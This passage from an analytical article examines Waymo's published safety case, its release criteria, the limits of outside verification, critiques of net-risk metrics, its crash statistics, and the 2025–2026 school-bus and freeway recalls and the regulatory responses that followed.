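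| | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Results of the tests attached to each requirement |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to emergencies, compared with the model driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic |
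| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules in tests and in service |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause grave injuries, and the search for new ones |
| Known and emerging problems | Conservative severity estimates | Handling of software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
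| | Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low" and progress in resolving them |
| | Field safety | New risks found in service, and any need to restrict the fleet |

Three levels of staff take part in the release decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins and later decides on the release. It can attach conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage, a gradual rollout, a smaller share of miles in a particular city, or a ban on driving in dense fog.

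Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that such different risks cannot currently be added up numerically, so the reviewers weigh the results by judgement. No criterion formally takes priority, and Waymo seldom concludes from a single failing indicator that the risk is unreasonable. But a single event can stop a release or restrict cars already in service, and both have happened.

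A formula would probably do no better than judgement, since a stranded car and a cybersecurity weakness have no common unit. But judgement also lets reviewers excuse a poor result. The 2023 paper said that a missed target would delay approval and lead to immediate engineering review. The 2025 paper does not say that every target must eventually be met. A release might therefore go ahead with a missed target if the Safety Board considered the overall risk acceptable.

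Kusano and colleagues give a small example of such judgement. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, a new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor because it braked early and hard instead of passing close by. The release still met the criterion, and Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, so it did no further testing. That decision may well have been right, but the reasoning depends on scenario details that only Waymo has.

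### What an outsider cannot check

Favarò and colleagues called their 2023 text "a methods paper, not a results paper", and in 2025 they left out targets and quantitative benchmarks. They said they did so because industry and regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. They also referred readers to other Waymo papers that explain how the company sets some of its targets.

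Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety*, which accompanied the 2023 paper, included "the actual results of validation tests" among the contents of a safety case. The published papers lack these results, so they describe a safety case but are not the case itself. Outsiders can see how Waymo frames its claims and part of its reasoning, but the evidence column in its internal tables consists of links to internal documents.

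Even for collision avoidance testing, the best documented of the criteria, Kusano and colleagues do not give the scores for the 35 groups or the reaction times they chose for the model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the software passed easily or narrowly, whether a model with slightly faster reactions would have outperformed it, or how later releases have done. Across all twelve criteria, they cannot check how strict the targets are, how often a release has missed one, or what the Safety Board decided when that happened. Waymo's crash record is public, but it comes from cars already on the road and cannot be used to judge whether the company had good grounds for releasing them.

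The American self-driving company Aurora has published a different part of its safety case. The top claim in the January 2023 version of its tree of claims is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". The five subclaims are that the vehicles are proficient, that they are fail-safe, that they are resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, that Aurora keeps improving them, and that Aurora is trustworthy. A lower-level claim is that Aurora monitors safety by measuring safety performance indicators. Aurora says that the complete framework has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, but Loba and colleagues point out that the public version includes no evidence for any claim. The structure of Aurora's argument is easier to follow than that of Waymo's, but Aurora has published less about how it tests a claim.

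Targets would be hard to evaluate even if companies published them, because the industry has not agreed on what they should be. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving (*In the Driver's Seat*, 2026). The interviewees reported no generally effective way to set acceptance criteria or to argue for the safety of systems that learn from data. One, who used structured safety arguments, still found it difficult to define "safe enough" at the top level. Two relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear, and two said time and resources affected how much they tested. The sample is small, and the researchers found seven of the nine through their own contacts. None was based in the United States, so the study is evidence of a common difficulty, not of how Waymo sets its targets.

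### Confirmation bias and independent review

When a company keeps its evidence private, how far outsiders can trust it depends largely on who inside the company has tried to find fault with it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, especially if they write the case after the design is finished. She has also criticised diagrams that break an argument into a tree of separate claims.

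Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects the bias with companies that treat the safety case as paperwork and produce it after the fact.

Favarò and colleagues answered Leveson directly in 2023 and conceded that her criticism might apply to Waymo's tables of claims too. Their main safeguard is to have the safety case written by people who neither own nor developed the methods it describes. The owners and other experts then check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The tables have columns for each argument's limitations and for the alternatives Waymo rejected. Waymo also uses STPA, a hazard analysis method from a handbook that Leveson co-wrote, to plan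 its track tests and remote operations.

These are sensible precautions, and the column for rejected alternatives should make it harder to ignore an awkward question. But the authors and all the reviewers work for Waymo, which wants to release the car. Waymo also hoped that publishing its approach would reduce concerns about bias. Publishing its targets before each evaluation and the results afterwards would do more to reduce them, because outsiders could then see whether it had changed a target to fit a result.

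In November 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how it manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors read Waymo's policies on writing claims and identifying evidence, and held interviews to check that staff applied them. According to Waymo, the safety case programme followed all the guidance on assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and met the international standard ISO 15026-2. A separate audit of remote assistance included a site visit of several days.

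In its announcement, Waymo did not report a verdict from TÜV SÜD on whether the cars were safe enough, or mention an assessment against UL 4600. Waymo wrote that the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor", a claim that goes well beyond the examination it described. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures and that they meet recognised standards, but a company can follow such procedures and still set its safety target too low.

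## Criticism and the road record, 2024 to 2026

In its safety case, Waymo claims the absence of unreasonable risk, but in its publicity it relies mostly on a positive risk balance, meaning that automated driving causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a car could meet either criterion and still be unacceptable. Their argument became a practical concern in September 2025, when Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses.

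### What the two tests miss

Carmakers usually judge unreasonable risk one hazard at a time. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks up. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, similarly looks for breaches of federal standards and for specific defects behind a pattern of harm. It has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall risk against human driving.

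A car with a poor safety record but no identifiable fault can avoid a recall. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Most drivers today are older and safer, so the roads might become much more dangerous, but investigators might find no defect to correct.

A positive risk balance would reveal that problem, but total injuries can fall while one group suffers more. In an invented example, human drivers injure 100 people a year in a district, including two child pedestrians. Automated cars replace the drivers and injure 20 people a year, including four child pedestrians. Total injuries have fallen by 80 per cent, but injuries to child pedestrians have doubled. Koopman calls a concentration like this a "risk hot spot" and expects the public to reject it whatever the total.

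Hot spots are hard to confirm when the numbers are small. If the true average were still two injured children a year, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in seven. The district would need several years of data, or a known cause in the software, to be sure that its children were in more danger.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, therefore want further conditions alongside a lower total.

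| Condition | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| No transfer of risk | Safer passengers at the cost of more danger to pedestrians |
| No negligent driving | Behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence |
| Conformity with safety standards | Predictions of safety without recognised engineering practice behind them |
| No specific dangerous behaviour | A recurring fault, such as driving into floodwater |
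| Ethics and fairness | Harm concentrated in a disadvantaged community |

A real example supports the criticism about fairness. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. But the Tenderloin is also among the busiest places in the country for emergency crews, so some concentration was likely however the cars behaved.

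Koopman treats each condition as a minimum, so greatly exceeding one does not make up for failing another. In his view, though, nobody should hold back a car that meets them all because it is imperfect. One objection is that failing one condition could keep a fleet off the road even while it was preventing hundreds of injuries. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying automated cars early prevents more harm than waiting for better ones. The objection is strongest when the only choice is between full service and none, but a company can often stop driving in the situations its cars handle badly and continue in others.

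Waymo already accepts part of the criticism in its published method. Favarò and colleagues require criteria for single events as well as for totals, and Waymo says it uses its safety case, not its crash statistics, to decide whether a release is safe enough. The remaining disagreement is about trade-offs and authority. Waymo's reviewers weigh their twelve criteria by judgement and the company sets the targets, whereas Koopman wants fixed minimums and a say for the other people affected.

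### The crash comparison

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles driven up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

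It counts crashes regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data also omit vehicles that made no contact.

The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges include chance variation in Waymo's crashes, modeled with a Poisson distribution, but not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

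| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. There were also 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. This is good evidence that risk has not generally shifted from passengers to people outside the car, although the published categories do not separate children from other pedestrians.

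Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At a human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, 271 million miles without a death would give only 93 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate was lower. Waymo also cites reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results make fewer deaths likely, but the fleet's road record has not yet demonstrated a reduction.

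Koopman's main objection to such comparisons is that robotaxis are new, well-maintained cars with modern safety equipment, while the human average includes old cars, drunk drivers and teenagers. Waymo has a partial answer from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which compared its cars with human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. Waymo's injury claims were 90 per cent lower than those for the newer human-driven cars and 92 per cent lower than those for human-driven vehicles of all ages, so vehicle age explains little of the gap.

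Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night, and it has no reliable mileage figures for sober drivers alone. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent.

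There are few independent checks, given how many results have been published. Waymo's researchers wrote the main papers, which passed peer review, and the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the insurance research with Waymo. Outsiders can at least reproduce the calculations, because Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash in the federal records. In July 2026, Quartz reported that analysts had cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

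Koopman also objects that past miles may not predict the safety of new software. Waymo pools the miles from every release since its driverless service began, because splitting them by release would weaken the statistics. The pooled average can stay excellent long after an update makes one behaviour worse.

### Stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and the software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it.

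Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a software fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of those 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 police citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district recorded 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In a letter quoted by The Robot Report, the Austin district wrote that five of its 19 came after Waymo promised that an update would solve the problem. In one case, a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were loading and unloading. Waymo declined and maintained that its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo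 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January 2026, the Austin count had reached 24.

An incident in Austin on 12 January had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

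The main fix in November stopped cars from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus, but it did not address wrong answers from remote assistants. Waymo's remote assistance had passed an outside audit, announced two months earlier, and one mistake does not refute an audit of procedures. But if a safety case counts remote advice as a safeguard, it needs evidence of how often the advice is wrong and a justification for letting one answer move a car that has already stopped safely.

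In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman also doubts that Waymo's explanation covers the earlier violations, because many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. He calls the episode a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. Despite more than 100 million miles of experience, Waymo did not catch the fault in validation, and its repairs did not end the violations.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people still stands, so "collapse" is too strong a word for the whole argument. Koopman's point about the value of miles driven on older software is stronger. Waymo itself says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so earlier miles could not have revealed the fault.

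Waymo told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. That does not answer the complaint, because none of the violations led to a collision and so the crash statistics do not include them.

Koopman made his own rough comparison with human drivers. Austin had issued more than 7,000 school bus violations in an area of about 700,000 people, which he puts at about 1 per cent of drivers, while Waymo had 24 violations among some 200 cars, or 12 per cent. This probably exaggerates the gap, because a robotaxi on the road all day meets more buses than a private car. Violations per bus encountered would be a fairer measure. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses, but the recall report does not give the figures.

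Waymo has not published how the August release scored on its release criteria, so one can only infer which of them should have caught the fault. The most obvious is compliance with the rules of the road, followed by behaviour near vulnerable road users. Collision avoidance testing would probably have missed it, since the cars could still brake for a child. The criterion on impeded progress may have worked against safety, because it favours cars that do not hold up traffic, and the fault arose from a feature with a similar purpose.

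Once the cars were in service, the criteria for software bugs and field safety should also have applied, since the worst plausible outcome was a car hitting a child. Koopman argued that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its ODD until it had a proven fix, for example by avoiding bus routes at loading times. That would have met the district's request with little effect on the rest of the service. A safety performance indicator, such as the number of times a car moves before the stop arm retracts, could have triggered the restriction.

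On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked on 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have made violations less frequent. The fault had been on the road for only about two months before the fix, so most of the violations could have occurred in the longer period afterwards even if they had become much rarer. NHTSA withheld the total, according to the blog Bot Mutiny in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate the change.

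Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause by September 2026.

### Freeways, regulators and the law

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of its cars had entered a construction closure and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and paused freeway driving in its other markets. It then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers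 (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. NHTSA had announced a recall over closed freeway construction zones earlier in the year, when Waymo had no final remedy. The crash comparison excludes freeways, so it cannot be used to judge how serious these failures were.

California changed Waymo's deployment permit without needing to find a flaw in the company's safety case. Federal regulators also act mainly on what cars do on the road. Koopman and Widen describe the federal safety standards as tests of particular features, designed mostly for conventional vehicles. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case. Federal reporting rules already make crash reports and recall notices public, but not safety cases.

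European law requires more before a car reaches the road, which matters to Waymo because it plans to operate in London and Munich. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle must give an approval authority documentation to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. This documentation serves much the same purpose as a safety case, but it is written for the authority and its technical experts, not the public.

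Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

In January 2026, United Nations negotiators completed a draft regulation on automated driving that goes further. It explicitly requires a safety case, which approval authorities would assess, and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The draft would become American law only through a separate decision by the US government.
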